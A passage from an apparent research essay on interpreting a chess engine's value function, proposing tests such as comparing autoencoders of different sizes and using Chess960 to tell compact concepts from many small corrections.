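Suppose a pattern occurs in one position out of a thousand and changes the value by 0.1. If the value has a standard deviation of 0.5, the pattern accounts for 0.004% of the variance. About 6,250 independent patterns like this would account for a quarter of the variance. An average position would contain about six of them, but a player would gain almost nothing by learning any one.

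In the experiment above, the gain would then rise slowly with the number of features, and none would stand out. The number of features in the dictionary can't be used to distinguish compact concepts from many small corrections, because the researchers choose it. They could instead train several autoencoders of different sizes from different random starts. A compact concept should reappear in most of them, while each autoencoder might divide a large collection of small corrections differently.

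Chess960, which shuffles the back rank, can also test whether a feature depends on familiar arrangements of pieces. If a feature found in standard chess still improves predictions of Leela's value in Chess960, it probably does not depend on them. The searchless transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays much worse in Chess960, as we would expect if it relied heavily on familiar arrangements. But it learned to imitate Stockfish, so it is weak evidence about Leela.

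The evidence from proposed rules is also mixed. Most of the discriminating rules that Press and Golubev collected involve familiar ideas such as material and passed pawns. Among four of the language models, the accepted rule that overlapped least with the other models' rules compares pins and lines of attack. It was true only 1.16 percentage points more often in the better positions than in the worse ones. This would make sense if the large effects already have names and the rest are small, or language models may just be bad at proposing rules that no human has written down.
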